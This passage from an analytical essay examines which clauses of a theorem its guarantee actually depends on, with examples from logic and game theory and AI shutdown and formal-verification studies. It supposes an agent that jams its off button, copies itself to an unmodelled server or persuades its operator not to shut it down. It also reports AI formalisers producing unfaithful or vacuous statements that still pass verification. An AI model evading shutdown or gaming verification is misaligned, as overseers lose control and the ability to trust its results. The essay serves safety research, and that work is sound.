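| Receiving and sending | In the same step | In separate steps |

If all five are favourable, the computers can reach agreement however many of them crash. This remains true if any one of the five becomes unfavourable, so someone who changed them one at a time would conclude that none matters. But if delivery time and message order both become unfavourable, the system can't tolerate a single crash.

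Agreement becomes impossible when crashes can hide a decisive event. Suppose one computer takes the step that settles the outcome, sends messages about it and then crashes. A limit on delivery time forces those messages to arrive soon. A fixed delivery order also forces them through, because the network can't deliver later messages first. Either rule is enough, but with neither, the network can delay the messages for any length of time.

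The five choices give 32 combinations, and Dolev and colleagues solved them all. In one of the four minimal combinations that tolerate any number of crashes, messages arrive within a time limit, a computer can send to everyone at once, and it receives and sends in the same step. If any amount of time can pass between receiving and sending, the system can't tolerate even one crash. If a computer can send to only one other per step, the system tolerates one crash but not two, since hiding the decisive message now requires both its sender and its receiver to crash. The guarantee therefore depends on what counts as one step, even though that definition looks like a minor detail.

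In alignment, Freedman and Gleave relaxed assumptions of the off-switch game, and Krakovna and colleagues tested pairs of choices by combining each baseline with each deviation measure. Testing everything soon becomes impractical, because twenty clauses with two versions each give 190 pairs of clauses and over a million combinations of versions. The method also covers only the clauses that somebody lists. For example, all 32 combinations assume that the computers follow deterministic rules. Computers that can make random choices can reach agreement with probability 1 in various settings where deterministic rules fail.

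### Mapping definitions that agree on every case

A third method is to collect rival definitions and, for each pair, prove that one implies the other or show that it does not, as Bellare and colleagues did for encryption. Results by Barkley Rosser and Solomon Feferman show why this work is needed even when two definitions give the same answer in every case.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to theories that include the usual axioms for whole numbers and whose axioms a computer could list. If such a theory T is consistent, meaning it never proves both a sentence and its negation, then T cannot prove its own consistency. Stating this precisely requires numbering all sentences and proofs, then writing a formula, called a provability predicate, that is true of a sentence exactly when T has a proof of it. "T is consistent" then becomes "0 ≠ 0 is not provable".

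Rosser's predicate adds a clause: a proof counts only if no proof with a smaller number establishes the opposite. If T is consistent, this clause never excludes anything, because no sentence has a proof on both sides. The standard predicate and Rosser's are therefore true of exactly the same sentences. But T can prove its consistency in Rosser's sense:

1. T has a proof of the opposite of 0 ≠ 0. Suppose that its number is 5,000.
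2. T can check every number up to 5,000 and confirm that none of them is a proof of 0 ≠ 0.
3. Any proof of 0 ≠ 0 must therefore have a larger number, so proof 5,000 disqualifies it.

The two predicates agree on every sentence only if T is consistent, which is what is in question. An inconsistent theory could also pass Rosser's test, as long as its proof of the opposite came first. Passing the test therefore gives no assurance that T is consistent, although the sentence T proves seems to express its consistency.

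Feferman kept the standard notion of proof and changed the description of the axioms. In his version, an axiom counts only if no contradiction follows from the axioms up to and including it. If T is consistent, every axiom counts. But T can prove that no contradiction follows from the axioms that count, because a contradiction would use only finitely many of them, and the last one used would then not count.

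Kurahashi (2019), in *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem*, sets out three conditions on a provability predicate that are enough for Gödel's theorem:

- If T proves a sentence, T proves that the sentence is provable.
- T proves that whenever "A implies B" and A are both provable, so is B.
- T proves that whenever a sentence is provable, its provability is provable too.

No Rosser-type predicate meets both the second and third conditions. Depending on how the proofs are ordered, it may meet one or neither. Feferman's predicate meets the first two but not the third. *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (2024) points out that these conditions rule out Rosser's predicate and also let logicians derive the theorem without returning to the details of the numbering.

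The choice of sentence to express consistency also matters. The table compares the three conditions above with an older set David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published in 1939. "Unprovable" means the conditions guarantee that T can't prove the sentence. "Sometimes provable" means T can prove it for some predicates that meet the conditions.

| Sentence expressing consistency | Hilbert and Bernays's conditions | The three conditions above |
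| --- | --- | --- |
| No sentence is provable along with its negation | Unprovable | Unprovable |
| 0 ≠ 0 is not provable | Sometimes provable | Unprovable |
| At least one sentence is not provable | Sometimes provable | Sometimes provable |

For the standard predicate, these are three ways of expressing the same fact. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) varies five choices one at a time: the provability predicate, the sentence expressing consistency, the theory, the numbering and the description of the axioms. Changing any one of them can make Gödel's second theorem fail. The first incompleteness theorem, that some sentence is neither provable nor refutable, is much less sensitive to these changes because it doesn't matter what that sentence means.

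An alignment theorem can have the same problem if a definition has a clause that makes no difference for safe systems. Suppose we count an agent's action as harmful only if the agent's safety monitor has not approved it. If the monitor never makes mistakes, this definition and the ordinary one classify every action the same way. But a proof that the agent never does harm in the new sense would also apply to an agent whose monitor approves everything.

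### Independent definitions and combined systems

Some definitions are interchangeable. In the 1930s, Alonzo Church defined computable functions using rules for rewriting symbols, Alan Turing using an imaginary machine with a tape, and Kurt Gödel, building on an idea of Jacques Herbrand, using systems of equations. All three definitions describe the same functions. When people start from different ideas and reach equivalent definitions, the details of each version are probably not load-bearing for the question they share.

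Details of a definition that don't matter for one theorem may still matter for another. A Turing machine with one tape needs on the order of n² steps to check whether a string of n letters is a palindrome, while a machine with two tapes needs on the order of n. The number of tapes can therefore affect a theorem about what is computable within 10n steps, even though it doesn't affect theorems about what is computable with no limit on steps. Researchers may also agree on a definition because they inherited the same clause, as happened with the rule that invalid ciphertexts lose. Definitions of corrigibility haven't converged at all, so alignment researchers can't yet rely on agreement as evidence.

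Another test is to combine several systems that each meet the definition and check whether the combination meets it too. The hybrid argument does this for encryption, and it revealed the faulty clause in the definition of non-malleability. The shutdown theorem's caution condition, that stopping the system must leave the human no worse than neutral, fails this test. If either of two AI controllers can keep a power grid running, stopping one does no harm while the other is on, so each is cautious. But stopping both leaves the human 10 below neutral, so the pair fails the condition. Someone who discovers a fault that affects both controllers is in the same position as the owner of the indispensable system that Carey and Everitt wanted to rule out.

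Failing this test doesn't always mean that a definition is wrong. If each of ten agents keeps its expected cost below 1, their total can approach 10, but the designer can fix this just by setting lower limits. The test also covers only the combinations that someone tries.

### Replacing a yes-or-no property by a bound

Few real systems will meet a theorem's conditions exactly, so a theorist can allow an error of ε in a condition and calculate how much the conclusion weakens. If the weakening shrinks to zero along with ε, the guarantee degrades smoothly.

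The shutdown theorem does so under one extra assumption. Suppose the human misses a harmful situation with probability at most ε, and a miss lowers utility by at most L compared with shutting down. Expected utility is then guaranteed to be at least −εL, rather than at least 0. If ε is 0.001 and L is 1,000, this bound is −1. If the possible loss has no limit, no positive ε is small enough to keep the bound near 0. The exact theorem doesn't need a limit on the loss, so this method can reveal conditions that tracing the original proof would not.

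A theorem about shared concepts shows how much can depend on how researchers measure error. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent's internal concepts must be translatable into another's, which would help people understand what an AI system is thinking about. The concepts are latent variables, quantities that an agent doesn't observe but uses to explain what it does observe. For example, a room's temperature explains the readings of two thermometers. A latent is "natural" if it accounts for everything the observations have in common and can be worked out from any one of them alone. The guarantee assumes that both agents make exactly the same predictions.

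A guarantee that holds when two models make identical predictions may fail when their predictions are only nearly identical. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (johnswentworth, 2024) showed that two sets of predictions can be extremely close while their natural latents are very different. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues proved that, for a family of models that includes common language models, a small difference between two models' output probabilities doesn't guarantee that their internal representations are similar.

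Both results measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts outcomes drawn from another. johnswentworth and Lorell (August 2025) also used KL divergence in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, in a theorem about approximately natural latents. They replaced a latent with a new one, drawn at random using only one of the observations, and claimed a limit on how much worse the new one could be. Two months later, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that the theorem was false.

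*Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) then proved a similar theorem by measuring the errors with the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead. If the old latent misses the three conditions for being natural by ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃, the new one misses each by at most 5(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃). For example, if the old latent's errors are 0.001 each, the new one's are at most 0.015 each.

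One commenter suggested that the measure matters because KL divergence ignores outcomes with probability 0 under the first distribution, however likely they are under the second. Suppose an event has probability 0 under P and 0.01 under Q. The divergence from P to Q is about 0.01, but from Q to P it is infinite. The original theorem's condition weighted errors by one distribution, and its conclusion weighted them by another. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, and in this example is about 0.0035 in either direction.

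Another commenter objected that the theory needs what KL divergence measures, which is how much an agent loses by using the wrong model. Lorell isn't sure which measure is right. The new theorem is true, but it may not be about the kind of error that matters.

### When "almost" is worthless

Ariel Rubinstein's email game (1989) is the best-known case in which a guarantee does not degrade smoothly. Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2022) work through it with numbers in *Rubinstein's Proof*. Lizzi and Joanna each choose A or B. They get 2 each if both choose A on an ordinary day, which has probability 0.51, or if both choose B on a special day. Anyone who chooses B alone loses 4, and anyone who chooses A on a special day gets 0.

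Only Lizzi sees what kind of day it is. On a special day, her computer emails Joanna's, which automatically sends a confirmation. Lizzi's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message gets lost with probability ε, and the exchange stops at the first loss. Each woman sees how many messages her own computer has sent.

If the kind of day were common knowledge (both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end), they could choose B on special days and average 2. With the emails, both always choose A and average 1.02. Let ε be 0.01:

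1. On an ordinary day, Lizzi chooses A.
2. If Joanna receives nothing, the chance that it is an ordinary day is about 99%, so she chooses A.
3. If Lizzi has sent one message and received no reply, either her message or the reply got lost. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, because the reply could only get lost if her message had arrived. In that case Joanna chooses A. Choosing B would therefore earn Lizzi at most −4 × 0.5025 + 2 × 0.4975, or about −1, so she chooses A.
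4. If Joanna has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more, she faces the same odds about Lizzi, so she chooses A too. The argument repeats for every number of messages.

Making the email system more reliable doesn't help. If ε is one in a million, the computers exchange about a million messages on an average special day. Lizzi and Joanna then have very deep mutual knowledge, but still choose A. The outcome changes only when the chain of knowledge is infinite. *Faulty Communication* reports that the result also survives more realistic message timing and some versions with more players. But the result depends on each woman trusting the other to follow the whole chain of reasoning, however long it gets.

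Removing the confirmations solves the problem. If Lizzi's computer sends a single message, it arrives 99% of the time. Lizzi can choose B on every special day, for an expected value of 2 × 0.99 − 4 × 0.01 = 1.94, and Joanna can choose B whenever she receives the message. The confirmations do harm because they leave someone unsure, at every stage, whether the last message arrived.

Kajii and Morris (1995), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, asked in general which predictions survive a little uncertainty. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by deviating alone. They call it robust if every nearby game has an equilibrium with almost the same behaviour. A nearby game has the same players and actions, and with probability close to 1, every player knows that their own payoffs are the same as in the original game. Some games have only one equilibrium,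 which isn't robust even though any player who deviated from it alone would lose.

They also found a simple test. For each player, find how confident they must be that the others will play their part in an equilibrium before playing their own part is best. If these thresholds add up to less than 1, the equilibrium is robust. On a special day, each woman has to be at least 2/3 sure that the other will choose B, so the thresholds add up to 4/3 and B fails the test. The thresholds for A are 1/3 each, which add up to 2/3, so A passes. If a woman who chose B alone lost 1 instead of 4, the thresholds for B would also be 1/3 each and B would be robust. In the email game, a single delivered message would then be enough for both to choose B.

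The result also depends on the definition of "nearby". If nearby games may have only a limited number of possible situations, or if the players' information about payoffs must be independent, every strict equilibrium (one from which each player would lose by deviating) is robust. Strict equilibria also survive if, with high probability, the players have common p-belief in the original payoffs for a p close to 1. This means that everyone believes with probability at least p that the payoffs are the original ones, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone believes this, and so on. Common knowledge can therefore be approximated by slightly weaker belief at every level, but not by perfect knowledge at only the first million levels.

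### A procedure for a new alignment theorem

Someone who wants to know what a new guarantee depends on could work through these steps:

1. List every clause of the model, the conditions and the property. Include those that look like bookkeeping, such as what counts as one step, who moves first, who knows what, and what happens to invalid outputs.
2. Next to each step of the proof, write the clauses it uses. Delete any clause that no step uses, and add any assumption that is missing from the list.
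3. Replace each clause with the alternative a critic would prefer, and look for a counterexample with two or three possible outcomes. Then try pairs, starting with clauses that block the same failure in different ways, since either one may be covering for the other.
4. Compare the property with its closest rivals. Check whether they agree about unsafe systems as well as safe ones.
5. Put two of the systems in the same model, then let one of them build another.
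6. Allow an error of ε in each condition and calculate what happens to the conclusion. If it collapses for every positive ε, look for a different way of measuring "almost".
7. Rewrite the theorem with all the conditions that turned out to matter, and ask how anyone could check each of them in a real system.

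## Checking definitions by machine

Software can help check definitions. A proof checker verifies every step of a proof, and other tools search for unnecessary conditions in a theorem or for cases in which it fails. But none of them can confirm that a theorem expresses what its author meant, and this limitation matters more as AI makes proofs easier to produce.

### What a proof checker certifies

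The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean, a proof checker introduced in 2013. A user writes the definitions, theorem and proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers AI systems well suited to writing such proofs, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI can try again.

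However, the kernel doesn't check that the formal statement matches the informal one, as *SemantEq* (2026) points out. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the extreme value theorem, which states that a continuous function f on a compact set, such as the numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive, reaches a maximum. Formally, there is an x in the set such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in the set.

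If the author forgets to require that the set is nonempty, the statement is false, because an empty set contains no x. If the author swaps the quantifiers, the statement becomes "for every y there is an x such that f(y) ≤ f(x)". This is true of every function, since x can be y itself. The author will probably find the first mistake when nobody can prove the statement, but may never notice the second, because it makes the proof easier and Lean accepts the proof.

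Proofs have become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its AI model Claude wrote a complete, 13-million-line Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. The theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. A reader can check that line and see that leaving out "positive" would make it false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

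Statements about software are much longer. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and formal descriptions of the processor's instructions. Lean checks the proof, but people have to judge whether the specifications and descriptions are right. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the bottleneck has moved from finding proofs to choosing specifications and models.

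### How a bound enters a guarantee

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes security proofs that Claude wrote for 123 open-source libraries. The proofs are based on fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to try to make it crash. Claude proved that programs built from 239 of these tests exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, for every input under 64 MB. Rocq, another proof checker, checked the proofs.

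Each theorem assumes the input is under 64 MB, so it could be true of a library that mishandles larger inputs. Suppose a library reserves 40 bytes of memory for each byte of input and stores the total in a 32-bit number, which can't exceed about 4.29 billion. For a 64 MB file the total is about 2.6 billion, which fits. For a 110 MB file it should be 4.4 billion, but the number wraps around to about 105 million. The library then reserves far too little memory and writes past the end of it, which an attacker might exploit.

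Users can meet this bound by rejecting larger files before they reach the library. Other conditions are harder to enforce. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the theorems assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed memory budget and a model of how Linux behaves. The theorems don't rule out bugs elsewhere in the libraries. Where Claude had to patch a bug before finishing the proof, the theorem covers the patched code, not the version people may still be running.

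The property is also narrow. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would never crash, so it would pass unless the test included an assertion about the picture. Keles (2026) observes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things when they call a system "formally verified".

### Four tests of a toy shutdown theorem

Several kinds of tool can help to find out which clauses matter. To see how they work, consider a toy theorem about an agent with an off button. Time passes in steps. At each step, the operator may reach for the button, the button may register a press, and the agent and its helper may each be running. The theorem has four hypotheses:

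1. No blocking: if the operator reaches for the button, it registers a press.
2. Obedience: if the button registers a press, the agent is off at the next step.
3. No restarting: if the agent is off, it is also off at the next step.
4. No orphans: whenever the agent is off, its helper is off.

The conclusion is that if the button registers a press, the agent and its helper are off at every later step. To prove it, note that obedience turns the agent off, the ban on restarting keeps it off, and the helper is off whenever the agent is. Deleting each hypothesis in turn gives:

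| Deleted hypothesis | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| No blocking | Nothing, since the conclusion still holds |
| Obedience | The agent ignores the press |
| No restarting | The agent stops for one step and then starts again |
| No orphans | The agent stops but its helper keeps running |

The proof never uses the first hypothesis. Mathlib, Lean's main library, has an automatic check that flags unused hypotheses, so no one has to trace every clause by hand. But deleting the hypothesis would be a mistake, because an unused hypothesis can be a sign that the conclusion is too weak. This one is unused only because the conclusion is limited to presses that register, so an agent that jams the button satisfies the theorem that remains. The operator presumably wants a conclusion that begins "if the operator reaches for the button", and proving that requires all four hypotheses.

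Counterexample finders search for the failures in the right-hand column. Alloy, which Daniel Jackson's group developed at MIT, tries every case up to a size the user sets. Nitpick, by Jasmin Blanchette and Tobias Nipkow, does a similar job for the proof assistant Isabelle. Each step of the toy model has four yes-or-no facts and therefore 16 possible states, so there are 16³ = 4,096 possible three-step histories. A computer can check them all almost instantly, and they include a counterexample for every deletion that breaks the theorem.

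Jackson argues for searching only small cases because most false claims already fail in one, but some fail only in larger cases. Suppose we replaced the second and third hypotheses with only the assumption that the agent is off for 1,000 steps after a press. The conclusion would then be false, but a search of three-step histories would find no counterexample. When a search finds none, an AI system can try to prove the theorem without the deleted hypothesis. A proof would show that the hypothesis is unnecessary, but if the system finds no proof either, the question stays open.

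A vacuity check looks for theorems that are true only because the situation they describe can never occur. Suppose an engineer concerned with reliability adds a fifth hypothesis, that the agent is always running. The theorem is still true and Lean still accepts it. But a press would turn the agent off, so the five hypotheses together imply that nobody ever presses the button. The same hypotheses would also prove that the agent runs forever after a press. To catch this problem, the check has to test whether all five hypotheses can hold in a history that contains a press. Testing only whether the hypotheses are consistent would miss it, because they all hold in a history where nobody presses the button.

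Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM built automatic checks of this kind for computer chips in the 1990s. They reported that about 20% of specifications passed vacuously the first time engineers tried to verify a new design, and that these vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi later generalised the idea. In their definition, a specification passes vacuously if some part of it could be replaced by anything without changing the result. A checker only needs to try the most demanding replacement. In "every press leads to a shutdown", for example, it replaces "a shutdown" with something impossible. The new claim can be true only if nobody ever presses the button, so if it also passes, the original passed vacuously.

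The fourth test is mutation, which changes a clause slightly and runs the proof again. If the third hypothesis bans restarting only after a press, the proof still works. The original hypothesis was therefore stricter than necessary, and it excluded any agent that an operator switches on in the morning. If the conclusion requires the agent to be off in the same step as the press, the theorem fails, because obedience allows the agent one more step. That delay is harmless if a step lasts a millisecond, but not if it lasts as long as a whole task.

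All four tests can miss something that the model leaves out. Suppose the agent sees the operator approaching and copies itself to a rented server, but the model has no variable for the server. The theorem is still true, and deleting or mutating its clauses will not reveal the copy. Similarly, changing the 2005 Wi-Fi theorem would not have revealed that its model left out the step of installing the key.

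### How often AI-written statements are wrong

AI systems increasingly write the formal statements as well as the proofs. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) tested how well AI systems translate 227 university-level statements from four mathematics textbooks into Lean. A translation "compiles" if Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which could look things up and revise its work using Lean's error messages, produced compiling translations for 87.2% of the statements, but two AI judges accepted translations of only 57.7% of the statements as faithful. Three people then reviewed all 67 translations that compiled but failed with the judges, and a majority confirmed that 54 of them, or 27% of all the compiling translations, were wrong.

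In one case, the textbook says that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The agent's translation looks almost identical but is false, because Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition without containing the identity.

Lean's error messages contributed to the problem. Across several versions of the agent, access to them raised the share of statements that compiled by 49 percentage points, but the judges rejected the translations that made up 22 of those points. An agent that revises a statement until it compiles can easily change what the statement means.

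Newer models make far fewer mistakes. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements. GPT-5.2, as the only judge, rejected 54 of these, but a closer review by two newer models classified only 4 as real errors, or about 1% of what compiled. The true rate could be higher, because nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

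As errors become rarer, a judge's warnings become less useful. Suppose 10 of 1,000 translations are wrong, and the judge misclassifies 10% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. It flags 9 wrong translations and 99 correct ones, so a human reviewer has to dismiss 11 false alarms for each real error, and one wrong translation still gets through.

To test a doubtful safety argument in Lean, a system must translate false claims as faithfully as true ones, so that they remain false. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 steps from correct mathematical solutions, made a subtly wrong version of each, and asked eight AI systems to formalise both. All four systems that specialised in this task often turned wrong steps into provable statements, and the better they were at formalising correct steps, the more often they did this. General-purpose models did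 it much less.

One of the wrong steps was "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The right answer is 5 × 9 = 45. A specialised system called Kimina declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false conclusion follows from an impossible hypothesis. A vacuity check would have caught this by looking for a value of x that satisfies the hypothesis.

Studies of software have found similar problems. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published method in which an AI model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs for one standard set of tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs stated no property that their output had to have, so the verifier had checked only things like whether they terminate. Only 1.9% referred to a separately defined specification. Vempaty and colleagues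 caution that this figure alone doesn't measure how many proofs are empty, since a program can state a meaningful property without referring to such a specification.

In their own system, every proof does refer to a separate specification, yet 11% to 15% of the verified programs failed hidden tests. A specification can be too weak to exclude wrong answers. For instance, the specification for a program that should find the largest number in a list might only require the result to be at least 0. The program could then return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still pass verification.

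Tests can expose such weaknesses. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) ran test cases against 527 specifications that GPT-5.3-Codex had written and that compiled. Of these, 191 (36%) failed at least one test. When the same model judged those 191, it accepted 49. *VerusEval* (2026) uses three kinds of test, because a good specification has to accept correct outputs, reject wrong ones, and exclude inputs the program isn't meant to handle. A specification can also exclude inputs the program should handle. In an example from *VERINA* (2025), an AI-written condition required a number k to be less than the count of distinct elements in a list, which excluded the valid case where k equals that count.

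An AI system may also copy a program's mistakes into the specification it writes for that program. The 2026 paper *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* gave models faulty programs along with the requirements. Only about a quarter of the programs received a well-formed specification that matched the requirements. When a specification wrongly accepted a faulty program, it was usually because the specification described what the program did instead of what it should have done. This was the reason in 82% of such cases with GPT-5.5.

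These studies cover textbook theorems and short programs, for which a reviewer can usually identify the right answer. Nobody has a comparable set of correct and incorrect formal definitions of "manipulate" to test an AI-written one against.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

In their "guaranteed safe AI" programme, Dalrymple and colleagues want to use a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to provide guarantees for whole AI systems. A proof that the probability of violating the specification is below some limit could be enough. The verifier could check each plan that the neural network proposes and allow only those with a proof, without having to analyse the network.

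The Signal and fuzz-test proofs show that AI can now supply the verifier's part on a large scale, but they relied on an unusually good world model. Engineers design a processor to follow a written description of its instructions, so a formal version of that description predicts very well what the processor will do. A formal model of human bodies or societies is unlikely to be as accurate, because nobody designed them to follow a description.

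Andrew Dickson's main objection, in the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, starts from this difference. A proof is about symbols, and applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe it. Dickson argues that the dangers people worry about most, such as engineered diseases, involve systems far too complicated to model in enough detail. Even with a perfect model of the laws involved, a proof would need measurements of the starting conditions that nobody could collect. On this view, better provers don't help much, because proving isn't the main obstacle.

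Supporters reply that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. Engineers can keep a robot arm from hitting people without predicting where they will walk. If people move at no more than 3 metres per second and the arm can stop within half a second, it is enough for the arm to start braking whenever someone comes within 1.5 metres of its reach. The theorem assumes only these two limits, and engineers can test both.

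This reply works where such limits exist. For a chatbot, the designer would need a limit on how much a sentence can change what a person goes on to do, and no useful one is known. A model that allowed for every possible reaction would be cautious, but it would rule out every plan except saying nothing. A designer who assumes a tighter limit again relies on an unproved claim about people.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring the world while the system runs, and switching to a safe fallback if events depart from the model. This would catch some errors that nobody anticipated. But the monitor must detect the departure in time and the fallback must be safe, which, as the car on the winding road showed, can't be taken for granted.

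The specification raises a separate difficulty, because a property must be specified before it can be verified, and some properties can't be expressed in a given formal language (Wayne, 2026, *What TLA+ can and can't check*). TLA+, a language for describing software designs, treats a system as a set of possible histories and a property as a condition that each history must meet. Non-obstruction and low impact instead compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise. A designer can still express that comparison by putting two copies of the world in the model, but then has to decide what the agent does in the second copy. This decision is the choice of baseline, which caused many of the failures in the gridworld experiments.

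One could also ask AI systems to write the world model and the specification. The progress from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 on textbook statements makes this more plausible than it was a year earlier. But modelling an existing system is harder than translating a sentence. Tolmach and Klaus describe a benchmark in which Claude had to model Etcd, a database that implements the published algorithm Raft. Claude's answer was close to the model printed in the Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, the formal descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the real code.

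With software, developers can find such errors by running the model and the program on the same inputs and comparing the results. They can do the same for a robot arm, but not for an agent that might cause a catastrophe, because the test itself could cause one. Whole-world guarantees would have to rely on models that nobody can test in the cases that matter most.

The critics' case is much weaker against guarantees for individual components. Carey's small shutdown module is a good candidate for such a guarantee because it consists of code and hardware designed to follow a specification. With current tools, developers could plausibly prove that whenever the module registers a press of the shutdown button, it cuts the power to a particular machine. The proof would not cover whether the agent has talked the operator out of pressing the button or has already copied itself elsewhere.
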